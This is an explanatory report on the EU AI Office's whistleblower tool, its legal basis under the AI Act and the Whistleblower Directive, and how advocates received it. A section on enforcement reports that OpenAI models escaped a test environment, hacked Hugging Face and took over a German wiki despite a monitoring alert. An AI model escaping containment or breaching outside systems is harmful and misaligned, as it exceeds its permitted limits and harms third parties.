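# How whistleblower advocates and civil society received the EU AI Office's whistleblower tool

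## What is the AI Office's whistleblower tool, and what did advocates want from it?

The AI Act Whistleblower Tool is an online channel where people who work for or with AI companies can report suspected breaches of the European Union's AI Act, anonymously if they prefer. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, opened it on 24 November 2025. Organisations that support whistleblowers had been asking for something like it, and one of them had advised the AI Office on the policies behind it.

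### The laws behind the tool

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's law on artificial intelligence, and it applies in stages. Some of its duties fall on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other firms' products. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce large-scale ("systemic") risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. National authorities enforce much of the Act, but the AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so a worried engineer at a company like OpenAI would want to reach the AI Office.

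The EU's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), sets minimum standards for protecting people who report breaches of EU law that they learn of through their work. Member states had until December 2021 to write it into national law, so in practice a whistleblower relies on a national statute, such as the French or Irish one. The directive is not specific to AI and covers only breaches in listed fields, including product safety, consumer protection, privacy and network security.

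Within those fields, whistleblowers need "reasonable grounds to believe" that their information was true at the time and fell within the Directive's scope. They keep their protection even if an investigation later finds no breach. They can report through their employer's internal channel or go straight to a national authority. Going to the press or the public is riskier because the law protects it only under certain conditions, such as when an authority took no appropriate action within its deadline or the danger to the public is imminent.

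The AI Act provides that the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 87*. The Directive began to cover reports of AI Act breaches only in August 2026, more than eight months after the tool opened.

### Anonymity, confidentiality and retaliation protection

Anonymity, confidentiality and retaliation protection are easy to confuse, and a potential whistleblower who confuses them may badly misjudge the risk. Anonymity means the recipient of a report does not know who sent it. Confidentiality means the recipient knows, or could work out, who sent it and has a duty not to tell. Retaliation protection is a set of legal rights against dismissal, demotion or other harm that an employer inflicts because of the report.

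Koivula and Koch's 2025 guide for potential AI whistleblowers gives the example of an employee who reports that one of the most advanced models has inadequate cybersecurity, in breach of Article 55 of the AI Act. If the employee left out their name but attached an internal memo that only four people had ever received, anyone who showed the memo to the company would more or less identify the sender. This is why the Directive's duty of confidentiality extends to any information from which others could deduce the reporter's identity. However, where EU or national law requires disclosure for an investigation or a court case, the authority may reveal the reporter's name, normally after explaining its reasons to them in writing.

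If the company works out who sent the report without any help, the regulator hasn't broken confidentiality, but the worker is no longer anonymous and has only the protection against retaliation. The Directive requires member states to prohibit many kinds of reprisal, including dismissal, bad references and industry blacklisting. It also shifts the burden of proof. Once the worker shows that they made a report and suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. The employer can't use a confidentiality clause in the worker's contract to avoid these rules, provided the worker reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. People who reported anonymously and whose employers later identify them have the same rights.

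The AI Office can provide anonymity and confidentiality itself, through software and office rules, but it depends on national law and courts to protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

### How a report works

The first requirement is a professional connection to the company. According to the Commission's launch FAQ, as quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and members of a company's management or supervisory bodies meet this requirement. Contractors, suppliers and people outside the EU can also file. An employee in California, for example, may use the tool but would not have EU rights against retaliation.

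A whistleblower can write in any official EU language and attach documents. The software then opens a secure inbox where, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office can ask follow-up questions and the whistleblower can answer them and check on progress without giving a name. This makes anonymous reports workable, because investigators can ask what a document means or where it came from, which they could not do with an unsigned letter. Three staff members receive the reports, according to *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit formerly called OAISIS that supports insiders at AI companies. The staff need the whistleblower's consent before they share identifying information with third parties.

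After that the AI Office works to deadlines, which Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, set out. They follow the Directive's rules for national authorities closely, with small differences:

| Step | AI Office tool (Pingen) | National authorities under the Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm receipt | 7 working days | 7 days |
| Decide whether the case is one for this authority | 14 working days | No fixed period |
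| Give feedback on follow-up | 3 months, exceptionally 6 | 3 months, or 6 in duly justified cases |

The middle step matters because the AI Act divides enforcement between Brussels and the member states, and an insider may not know which of them handles a particular problem. The AI Office can investigate cases that fall to it and refers others to the appropriate national channel. "Feedback" means information about what the authority has done or plans to do, and why, so an investigation may take longer than three months.

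Descriptions of the tool differ on whether people may report something dangerous but possibly lawful. At launch, the Commission's FAQ, as quoted by AIWI, welcomed information about practices that may violate the AI Act and also about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". The Commission was also using narrower wording at the time. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025) quoted it as inviting reports of "potential violations of the law" that could endanger those things. By August 2026, the Commission's description of the tool referred to "harmful practices or other violations to the AI Act", where "other" suggests that the harmful practices are themselves violations. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, lists harmful practices and suspected infringements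 as alternatives.

The AI Office runs two other channels, but neither is much use to an insider with a concern about a model. Anyone can file through the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, but complainants must identify themselves, and the tool does not take complaints about the main duties of general-purpose model providers (Articles 53 to 55). The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* covers those duties, but it takes complaints only from companies that build products on someone else's model. That leaves the whistleblower tool for an employee who thinks their company has skipped a required risk assessment.

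### What advocates had asked for

The most prominent request came from people the Commission had appointed. In July 2025 the Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Nine of the thirteen, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety and security chapter, issued a joint statement about what else the EU needed to do. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition run by one of the nine, includes the statement and lists their names, including that of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

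In the statement, the nine named whistleblower protection as a gap in the law and recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated reporting channel. They wanted the channel to allow anonymous communication, and they wanted the AI Office to make sure people knew about it. They also asked that its users have "equal rights" with people who report to national authorities, for example on response timelines, options for public disclosure, and clarity about trade secrets. Most of the statement concerns other things, such as raising the staff of the AI Office's safety unit to 100.

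A gap in the Directive helps explain that last request. Under Article 6(4), someone who reports a covered breach to an EU body qualifies for protection on the same terms as someone who reports to a national authority. But the duties to acknowledge a report, follow it up and reply in time fall on "competent authorities", which the Directive defines as national ones. Before the tool existed, an insider who wrote to the AI Office therefore couldn't hold it to a deadline.

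The deadline also matters because a national authority's failure to act in time is one of the grounds on which a whistleblower may go public. The Directive describes external reporting only in terms of national authorities, so it is unclear whether silence from the AI Office would give the same right. The AI Office met the part of the request within its power by adopting deadlines and an anonymous inbox, but an internal policy cannot settle the legal questions about public disclosure and trade secrets.

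Koivula and Koch described the same confusion from the whistleblower's side. Santeri Koivula was an EU fellow at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, and Karl Koch is the founder of AIWI. They wrote in their guide that nobody yet knew how the reporting routes for AI Act breaches would work, because member states had not yet built the Act into their whistleblower laws. They thought direct reports to EU authorities were "likely possible" but expected whistleblowers to get the strongest protection by reporting to a national authority, which could then pass the case to Brussels. That route is awkward for concerns about frontier models (the most advanced ones), because the national authority would be handling a case in which only the AI Office can enforce the rules. Some countries did not even have an obvious authority to report to. Ireland, for example, lets whistleblowers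 report to "prescribed persons", regulators designated for particular subjects, but had not designated one for AI. Koivula and Koch cited the chairs' recommendation as a possible improvement to the direct route.

Blueprint for Free Speech, an advocacy group that awards a prize to whistleblowers, had reached a similar view. In *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI*, published on the day of the launch, it wrote that it and other organisations, which it did not name, had been advocating such a channel "for some time". It added that until then it had been unclear whether insiders could safely report concerns about the most powerful models to the AI Office.

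AIWI reported that insiders wanted the channel, citing two replies to a survey it ran in 2025 among people at frontier AI companies. One respondent thought a dedicated channel would be "extremely valuable", provided people could be certain that using it was authorised. The other expected it to make whistleblowing more routine. AIWI did not say how many people responded, which companies they worked for, how it found them or what it asked. The replies are decent evidence that some insiders felt the lack of a channel, but they don't show how many did, since AIWI was arguing for the channel and published only quotations it had selected.

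A few months earlier, AIWI had quoted other remarks from interviews with current and former insiders in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, part of a campaign about companies' internal reporting systems. One person found it uncomfortable even to ask about their employer's procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using them rather than dismissal. These remarks are only indirectly relevant to the AI Office's tool, because people who distrust their company's channel need somewhere else to go. AIWI still expected most concerns to surface inside companies first. It pointed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, where three-quarters of award recipients had initially tried to raise the matter internally.

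AIWI has documented a later survey much better than the 2025 one. It developed the later survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it, and invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take part. To keep out impostors, AIWI included questions about trivial details that only people inside those companies would know. AIWI has promised a report on the later survey, which may eventually show how widespread the demand is, but readers can't assume that the 2025 survey used the same methods.

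In a disclaimer at the end of its launch post, AIWI described itself as a "contributing stakeholder" that had given the AI Office subject-matter expertise while it was drafting the channel's policies and public communication. AIWI called this input limited and said that its comments on the finished channel were in line with its earlier advice. AIWI is therefore probably well informed about what the policies were meant to do, but when it praises them, it is partly praising the adoption of its own advice.

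## What did whistleblower groups praise, and has practice borne them out?

AIWI called the launch "excellent news". Most of its reasons were promises the AI Office had made, and a year later little public evidence shows whether the office has kept them. There is more public evidence about enforcement, which began in August 2026, but none of it shows whether whistleblowers' reports played any part.

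### AIWI's reasons

AIWI and Blueprint for Free Speech both described the tool as the world's first channel specifically for AI whistleblowers. A specialised channel can have staff who understand the technology, which AIWI thought would help insiders who weren't sure whether they should be worried. For example, an engineer who sees a model behave deceptively in a safety test, but doesn't know whether the company has to do anything about it, could describe the test anonymously to experts who have the power to intervene. AIWI still advises insiders to see a lawyer before they report, so it doesn't treat the AI Office's advice as a substitute for a lawyer's.

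AIWI's most specific praise was for confidentiality. The Directive's confidentiality rules apply to national authorities, but the AI Office voluntarily accepted the same standard, a step AIWI called "unprecedented for EU-level bodies". AIWI also judged the tool better than the Commission's whistleblowing channel for the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's two main laws on large online platforms, but didn't set out the comparison in detail.

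It also liked the three-person limit on who receives reports and the consent rule for identifying details. The limit matters because each additional reader could leak a report or recognise its sender. However, the AI Office could presumably change a voluntary policy more easily than a member state could repeal a law.

AIWI's other reasons were predictions. It expected that companies would have to tell their employees about the tool and would improve their internal channels in response. It said this had happened with other regulators' channels in the EU and the US. It also hoped that US regulators would use the tool as a template. California's attorney general was due to set up a whistleblower channel under SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, and a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act had been proposed. AIWI gave no evidence that anyone in the US planned to copy the AI Office.

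### Why would a US employee use it?

Many of the leading AI developers are American, so the tool will miss a lot if their US staff, who get no EU protection against retaliation, don't use it. AIWI argued that they might report anyway, for the same reasons that Europeans report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets: strong confidentiality, expertise and trust that the regulator can act. According to AIWI, people outside the US received 20% of the SEC's whistleblower awards in 2021. Koch made a similar comparison in Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, noting that US regulators accept tips from overseas even though they have limited power to protect the people who send them.

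The SEC's experience suggests that a regulator can get useful reports from people it can't fully protect. But as AIWI acknowledged, the SEC pays for successful reports and the AI Office doesn't. The 20% figure counts only people who received money, so it doesn't show how many of them would have come forward without an award. An award can also make up for a lost career, which matters to someone risking a well-paid job in a small industry.

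Trust in enforcement was also a weak reason in November 2025. The AI Office had no power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, and AIWI itself listed enforcement as unproven. The remaining reasons, confidentiality and expertise, may be enough for someone who is mainly worried about safety and doesn't expect the company to identify them, but the SEC's record is poor evidence that they are.

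Some US employees may also qualify for SEC whistleblower protection. AIWI thought they could if their information showed that the company had materially misled its shareholders, and that they wouldn't automatically lose this protection by reporting to the AI Office. But they would need to follow a separate procedure, and many safety problems don't involve misleading shareholders. An engineer whose company had told investors its models were secure would probably have a better case than one whose company had said nothing about security.

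### Blueprint's standard for other countries

Blueprint for Free Speech wrote that the Commission had "broken new ground". It argued that regulators investigating powerful companies need disclosures from insiders, and gave the example of Lukasz Krupski, the Tesla whistleblower who won Blueprint's European prize in 2023. It urged other countries to set up channels that are "comprehensive, accessible, anonymous and adequately staffed", with people who understand the technical issues. Blueprint thought California's SB 53 did not meet this standard, but didn't explain where the law fell short.

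The AI Office's tool meets part of the standard because it is anonymous and widely accessible, but the office may not have enough staff.

Digital Watch reported that experts had welcomed the Commission's openness about the tool's current limitations, but the only advocate it named was Koch. A general web search for reactions to the launch found no statement from other groups such as Transparency International or European Digital Rights. The search could easily have missed one, so it doesn't show whether they approved or cared.

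### What is known about the tool's use

AIWI wrote at the launch that it could not verify the safeguards in practice, and outsiders still can't. The European Commission's page about the tool gives no figures for reports received or their outcomes. Its press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which promotes the tool as one of several ways to support enforcement, gives none either. Figures may exist elsewhere, but without them outsiders can't tell whether insiders use the tool or whether the AI Office meets its deadlines.

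Confidentiality is especially hard to check because whistleblowers whose identities stay secret have good reason to keep quiet, so outsiders don't see when it works. Someone whose identity leaked might complain publicly, but an absence of known leaks would still be weak evidence of confidentiality, since we'd expect the same if hardly anyone had used the tool.

### Staffing

Before enforcement began, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave these figures in a parliamentary reply, as reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which gives some support to AIWI's point about expertise. In late July 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday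 with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. Both the 36 and the earlier figure of over 40 are less than half of the 100 staff that the chairs and vice-chairs of the Code of Practice's safety chapter had recommended for the safety unit a year earlier.

The AI Office is getting more staff, but accounts differ on when. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) reported that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together had 71 people, and that the Commission expected about 40 more posts during 2027. These are probably mostly the same posts, in which case many of the new staff will arrive more than a year after the tool opened.

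These figures don't measure how much time staff have for whistleblowers. The three people who receive reports may be able to acknowledge them promptly, but specialists must also assess some reports, such as one about a flawed test for dangerous capabilities, and they may be busy evaluating models and reading companies' replies.

### The first enforcement steps

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, request access to models, require companies to reduce risks, have models withdrawn from the market and fine companies up to 3% of global annual turnover. It prefers to start with private discussions with companies, called "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. A whistleblower's report could therefore lead to changes at a company without the public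 hearing about it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler wrote that companies whose models pose systemic risks received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests about safety, security and how they train their models.

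The security questions may have gone to fewer companies than that. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarised a report by the news site Euractiv, linked the figure of more than 30 to separate requests about copyright and described the security requests as going to selected developers of the most advanced models. The security requests covered how the companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give to external evaluators and whether they act on the evaluators' safety recommendations. Employees would often know whether their company's answers were true, so the tool could help check them.

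In October, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models. The requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after the companies' AI agents had hacked outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been and what they had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

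This is real progress on the point that AIWI had called unproven, although Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (quoted in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). None of these accounts links a request to a whistleblower. A link may still exist, because the AI Office would have good reason to hide one. A company that learned a tip had prompted a question might start looking for the person who sent it.

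### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had been one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

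An internal team at OpenAI noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet from their test environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool also raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. The AI Office's tool had been open for seven months by then, so an employee who disagreed with that decision could have reported it anonymously.

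If Benifei was right, either nobody did so or the report didn't make the AI Office aware of the hack. But the incident is weak evidence that the tool failed. A member of parliament wouldn't normally know about a confidential report, and OpenAI's staff may not have realised how serious the signs were. They also weren't assured of EU protection against retaliation for reporting a breach of the AI Act.

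It was also unclear whether there was a breach to report. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it had never released.

A whistleblower channel can't help when nobody inside the company has noticed the problem. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Catching such cases depends on better monitoring.

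### Calls to publish figures on reports

Two responses to the Commission's review of the Whistleblower Directive asked for data that would make channels like this one easier to judge. Neither was specifically about the AI Office's tool. The first came from the Network of European Integrity and Whistleblowing Authorities (NEIWA), whose members are public authorities. NEIWA (2026) found that many member states give the Commission incomplete data on whistleblowing and that the figures often can't be compared. It wanted the Directive to oblige external reporting channels to "systematically collect and publish standardised data". It also observed that many reporting channels formally exist but employees don't trust them, partly because they doubt anyone will follow up.

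The second came from the European Pirate Party, whose *Consultation Response* proposed that every competent authority publish each year how many reports it received, what they were about and what came of them. The party argued that without this information, civil society can't tell whether authorities act on reports or overlook certain kinds of wrongdoing. It also wanted the data in a standard machine-readable format so that people could compare countries.

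The party said that such reports needn't reveal anyone's identity. That is easy with totals, but harder with detailed categories when there are few reports and few companies. For example, if the AI Office announced receiving one report about the theft of a frontier model, the company concerned might recognise itself and start looking for the source. The AI Office could avoid this by publishing only broad categories or by combining several years' figures.

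A change to the Directive might not bind the AI Office, because the Office is not a national authority. The Office could still publish figures voluntarily, just as it voluntarily adopted the Directive's confidentiality standard. Even a yearly count of reports, with the share it answered on time, would let outsiders check some of what AIWI praised.

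## How exposed were whistleblowers before August 2026, and what changed then?

For the first eight months after the tool opened, an employee fired for reporting a breach of the AI Act had no clear protection under EU law. The Whistleblower Directive has covered such reports since 2 August 2026, but it does little for staff outside the EU. Inside the EU, whistleblowers still depend on national laws, which vary greatly in quality.

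### The eight-month gap

The AI Act's duties took effect before its protection for people who report breaches of them. The law firm WSGR explained that companies releasing a general-purpose model on or after 2 August 2025 had to follow the Act's rules for such models straight away. Article 87, which applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act, took effect a year later. So when the Commission was asking insiders to report breaches in November 2025, the protection for doing so was still months away.

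The Commission warned in its FAQ, which Creatives Unite quoted, that "currently, there is no legal protection against retaliation by your employer" for breaking a non-disclosure agreement to report a potential breach of the Act. Much of what an insider knows about a model's security is confidential, so an employer might have had grounds to sue a whistleblower as well as fire them.

The Law Society of Ireland reported that the Commission also said the Directive might already cover some AI-related activities, particularly those linked to product safety, consumer protection, personal data or information security. *Whistleblowing in Focus*, a briefing for companies by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, said the same. Pingen described confidentiality as the main safeguard for everything else.

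A cautious insider could have waited until August. The AI Office didn't get its formal enforcement powers until then either, so a report in March couldn't have led to an immediate fine. But the AI Office was already discussing compliance with companies, and it could have used a tip to decide what to ask them. Someone who thought thieves might steal a model the next month would also have had a good reason not to wait.

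A late round of changes to the AI Act did not move the August date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reported that the EU published the amending law on 24 July and that it would enter into force three days later, less than a week before Article 87 was due to apply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not amend Article 87, as its amendments skip from Article 77 to Article 95. It changed some exceptions in Article 113, which sets the Act's start dates, but kept the general date of 2 August 2026.

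The Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. If an employee reported in autumn 2026 that a hiring system lacked the safeguards required by those rules, there might be no breach of the AI Act, because the rules would not yet apply.

### Did the Directive already cover the AI Act?

AIWI thought the gap was smaller than the Commission suggested. It pointed out that many breaches of the AI Act may also violate existing product safety laws, which the Directive already covers. This seems right, since if an AI control system fails to stop a factory machine when someone reaches inside, an employee can report a breach of the machinery rules without mentioning the AI Act. Digital Watch attributed a similar point to Koch and described the result as potentially "partial protection".

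But AIWI also argued, much more boldly, that the AI Act is itself a product safety law, so the Directive already covered breaches of it. The premise is reasonable. In the text hosted by ETO, a project that catalogues AI laws, Article 2(9) of the AI Act preserves the rules in "other Union legal acts related to consumer protection and product safety". The word "other" suggests that the drafters considered the AI Act one of these laws too.

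Article 2 of the Directive covers breaches of the laws set out in its Annex, not of product safety laws in general, and the EU's consolidated text from December 2024 doesn't name the AI Act there. The Annex also includes the laws on manufactured products listed in a separate regulation on market surveillance, so legislators could have brought the AI Act in by adding it to that list. But the AI Act amended neither that regulation nor the Whistleblower Directive, according to the list of amended laws in its full title. Legislators did add the Digital Markets Act and the EU's law on crypto-assets to the Directive's Annex when they passed them.

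Article 87 would also have been unnecessary if the Directive already applied, although legislators do sometimes write a clause just to remove doubt.

Another part of Article 2 might have given AIWI a better argument. It covers "breaches relating to the internal market", whether or not the law breached is in the Annex, and the AI Act is an internal market law. But so are many of the laws in the Annex, and there would have been little point in listing them if this clause already covered them. A court might have accepted the argument, but a whistleblower would have taken a big risk by relying on it.

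AIWI's argument could in principle have helped a whistleblower even if it was wrong, because the Directive requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the information fell within its scope. An engineer could say that they had read AIWI's post and believed it. But the employer could reply that the Commission took the opposite view in its FAQ, and that AIWI told insiders in the same post that they would "not have legal protection from retaliation in the EU" until August 2026. Koivula and Koch had also written in an earlier guide that the Directive did not yet cover violations specific to the AI Act.

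AIWI was right to give the cautious advice. If a court had rejected its argument, the whistleblower would have paid for the mistake.

### One engineer, four reports

Suppose an engineer works for a company that released one of the most advanced AI models in late 2025. The engineer finds that outsiders could easily steal the model and reports this through the AI Office's tool as a breach of Article 55. The company identifies the engineer as the source and promptly fires them. The table shows how the engineer's legal position depends on the date, the contract and the subject of the report.

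| Date of report | Contract | Subject | EU protection against retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | EU | Weak model security | Doubtful |
| September 2026 | EU | Weak model security | Yes, through national law |
| September 2026 | Californian, working in California | Weak model security | No |
| March 2026 | EU | Data protection breach | Yes, through national law |

In March, the engineer's best hope of protection is to show that the weak security also broke one of the laws in the Annex. The Annex lists the EU's 2016 directive on network security, but that directive imposed duties only on certain kinds of company, and an AI developer may not be one of them. National law might also protect the engineer, because the Whistleblower Directive allows member states to cover people who report on subjects outside its scope. Otherwise, the engineer can rely only on ordinary employment law.

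The engineer's protection is less clear if they report in March and the company identifies and fires them in September. Article 87 is a single sentence with no rule for reports made before it took effect, so a court would have to decide.

An engineer on an EU contract who reports in September is much better off, because the company has to justify firing them. Their report would probably contain trade secrets, but disclosing these is lawful if the report meets the Directive's conditions. The engineer also isn't liable for how they obtained the documents, unless they committed a separate crime to get them, such as hacking into a colleague's account. And the company can't rely on a contract in which the engineer waived these rights or agreed in advance to arbitration.

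According to WSGR, companies generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act. If the engineer's report concerned one of these models, there might be no breach yet. The engineer could still qualify for protection if they reasonably believed there was a breach, but their case would be harder.

The Californian engineer can send the same report but gets no EU protection if the company fires them. AIWI said the protection applies to people whose contracts are under EU law. Koivula and Koch included a wider group, counting people based in the EU on a non-EU contract as well as people elsewhere on an EU contract. Citizenship makes no difference. On their reading, the engineer would be covered if they worked from the company's Paris office, even on a Californian contract. The Directive has no clause on territory, so courts may have to settle unusual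 cases, such as someone who works remotely from Lisbon for an employer in San Francisco. An engineer who lives and works in California has to rely on US law for protection, but has other reasons to use the tool, such as its confidentiality.

In the last case, the engineer reports in March that the company trained its model on customers' private messages without a lawful basis. The engineer is better protected than a colleague who reports weak security on the same day, because the Annex names the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

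However, the AI Office doesn't enforce the GDPR. AIWI thought whistleblowers could keep their protection even if the AI Office was the wrong channel. The Directive partly supports this view, but it refers to people who report to "relevant" EU bodies, so a national data protection authority would have been a safer choice. The European Pirate Party complained that even such authorities often focus more on investigating the breach than on protecting the person who reported it.

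Some concerns fall under more than one law. If the weak security had also exposed users' conversations, the engineer could have reported it in March as a data protection problem. A whistleblower might miss this without a lawyer, which is a good reason to follow AIWI's advice and see one first.

### The AI Office can't stop a dismissal

In August 2026, the AI Office gained powers to enforce companies' duties under the AI Act, for example by fining a company for poor model security. These powers don't let it order the company to rehire an engineer fired for reporting the problem. Blueprint for Free Speech was therefore wrong to write that "the Office's powers to protect whistleblowers from retaliation" would begin that month, and a whistleblower who believed it might look for help in the wrong place.

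National law and courts are responsible for protecting whistleblowers from retaliation, so an engineer fired in Munich would bring a case in a German court under German law. The Directive requires member states to penalise employers who retaliate and to ensure victims can get full compensation. On its page about the tool, the European Commission promises to keep whistleblowers' identities confidential but doesn't offer to protect their jobs.

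To use these rights, a whistleblower normally has to give up their anonymity, because they must prove that they made a report. But they usually have no reason to identify themselves before the company retaliates. Messages in the tool's secure inbox could presumably serve as evidence, so keeping access to the inbox would be sensible.

### National laws still fall short

By July 2025 every member state had formally written the Directive into national law, according to Koivula and Koch, but the Commission had not yet confirmed that all of these laws met the Directive's standards. The anti-corruption group Transparency International reviewed the national laws and found that 25 of the 27 needed amendment to meet the minimum standards in at least one of four areas, according to its summary, *EU Whistleblower Protection*.

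A law could fail that test because of one small defect, so the more detailed findings are more useful:

- Only 12 countries had laws that covered a wide enough range of wrongdoing.
- Nine did not penalise all forms of retaliation, obstruction of reporting or breaches of confidentiality.
- Eleven guaranteed both full financial compensation and other remedies, such as getting the job back. Another eight guaranteed only the full financial compensation, which leaves eight that guaranteed neither package.

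The review came about three years after the 2021 deadline, so some countries may have improved their laws since. It also wasn't about AI.

A further problem is that some member states might be slow to implement Article 87, as Koivula and Koch warned. The AI Act applies without a national statute, but whistleblowers rely on one for their protection. If a country's whistleblower statute lists the laws it covers and nobody has added the AI Act, an employer could argue that the whistleblower has no claim. A court might well reject this argument, but the whistleblower could wait a long time for a ruling.

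Courts can also read the Directive's protections narrowly. Transparency International described the case of Jan Benýšek, who ran the insolvency division of the Czech Ministry of Justice and accused his superior of interfering in insolvency exams. The government then abolished his position in a reorganisation. Czech courts ruled that the protection against retaliation didn't apply to structural changes, even though the Directive bans "any form of retaliation", including dismissal. Benýšek eventually won his old job back in an open selection process, which Transparency International credited more to public pressure than to the law. An AI company could similarly try to get rid of a whistleblower by closing their team.

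Other cases have gone better. In Ireland in 2023, an adjudication officer awarded €91,000, or five years' pay, to a massage therapist who lost her job after refusing to provide sexual services and who reported her employers. But one generous award in Ireland doesn't show what whistleblowers in other countries, such as the Czech Republic, can expect.

Whistleblowers may also struggle to find a public body that will help them before they get to court. Transparency International's *Whistleblowing Authorities in Europe* found that no country's institutions provided everything needed to make whistleblower laws work, including advice, protection against retaliation and enforcement. The reasons it gave included limited resources and weak coordination.

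The European Pirate Party argued that these weaknesses make it rational to stay silent, because employers who know that penalties are low and that a case will take years have little to fear from retaliating. The party cited the Commission's 2024 report on the Directive, which found that penalties in some countries were too low to deter employers.

It asked the Commission to set mandatory minimum standards for penalties. The Directive requires penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" but sets no amounts. The AI Office can fine a large AI company up to 3% of its turnover for weak security, but the national penalty for firing the engineer who reported the problem may be much smaller.

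The party also wanted courts to be able to reinstate whistleblowers provisionally while their cases continue, if they can show an initial link between the report and the harm. The Directive already requires interim relief, but only "as appropriate" and "in accordance with national law", which gives countries wide discretion. Provisional reinstatement would help an engineer who can't afford years without a salary more than eventual compensation would. It would be less attractive to someone who would have to return to a hostile team, and it can't help a whistleblower who has already left the company.

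Finally, the party asked for enforceable deadlines, contact points and clear rules on jurisdiction when the retaliation comes from a different member state. It called this strengthening the cooperation rules in Article 24, but that article bans waiving whistleblowers' rights, so the party was in effect asking for new rules. Even if these rules were adopted, cooperation between member states would not apply to a parent company in California that cancelled a Dublin engineer's shares in retaliation.

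## Are people protected when they report dangers that break no law?

EU law usually doesn't protect people who report dangers that break no law. When the tool launched, the Commission welcomed reports of other dangerous activities as well as breaches of the AI Act, but the Whistleblower Directive protects people only when they report breaches of the EU laws it covers. An engineer could therefore use the tool to report a real danger that no law forbids and have no EU protection if the company found out and fired them.

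AIWI told insiders that the AI Office could assess their concern and give feedback even if it didn't amount to a violation. But people who didn't qualify for legal protection would have only the office's promise of confidentiality, which is little help once the company identifies the source. The European Commission has since adopted narrower wording, which reduces the mismatch between the concerns people are told they can raise and those the law protects them for raising, but doesn't extend protection to anyone else.

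### How far the Directive stretches

An engineer who misreads a test result or misjudges whether a complicated rule applies can still qualify for protection, because the Directive requires only reasonable grounds. The Directive also covers breaches that are very likely to occur, so nobody has to wait until the company releases an unsafe model. But someone who wrote "I know this is legal, but it frightens me" would struggle to show later that they thought they were reporting a breach.

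The Directive's definition of a breach also includes conduct that would "defeat the object or the purpose" of a rule. Koivula and Koch said this covers the "spirit of the law", including attempts to get around its wording. For example, the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than a certain amount of computing power. If a company artificially split one training run into several to stay under that limit, an employee could report the evasion.

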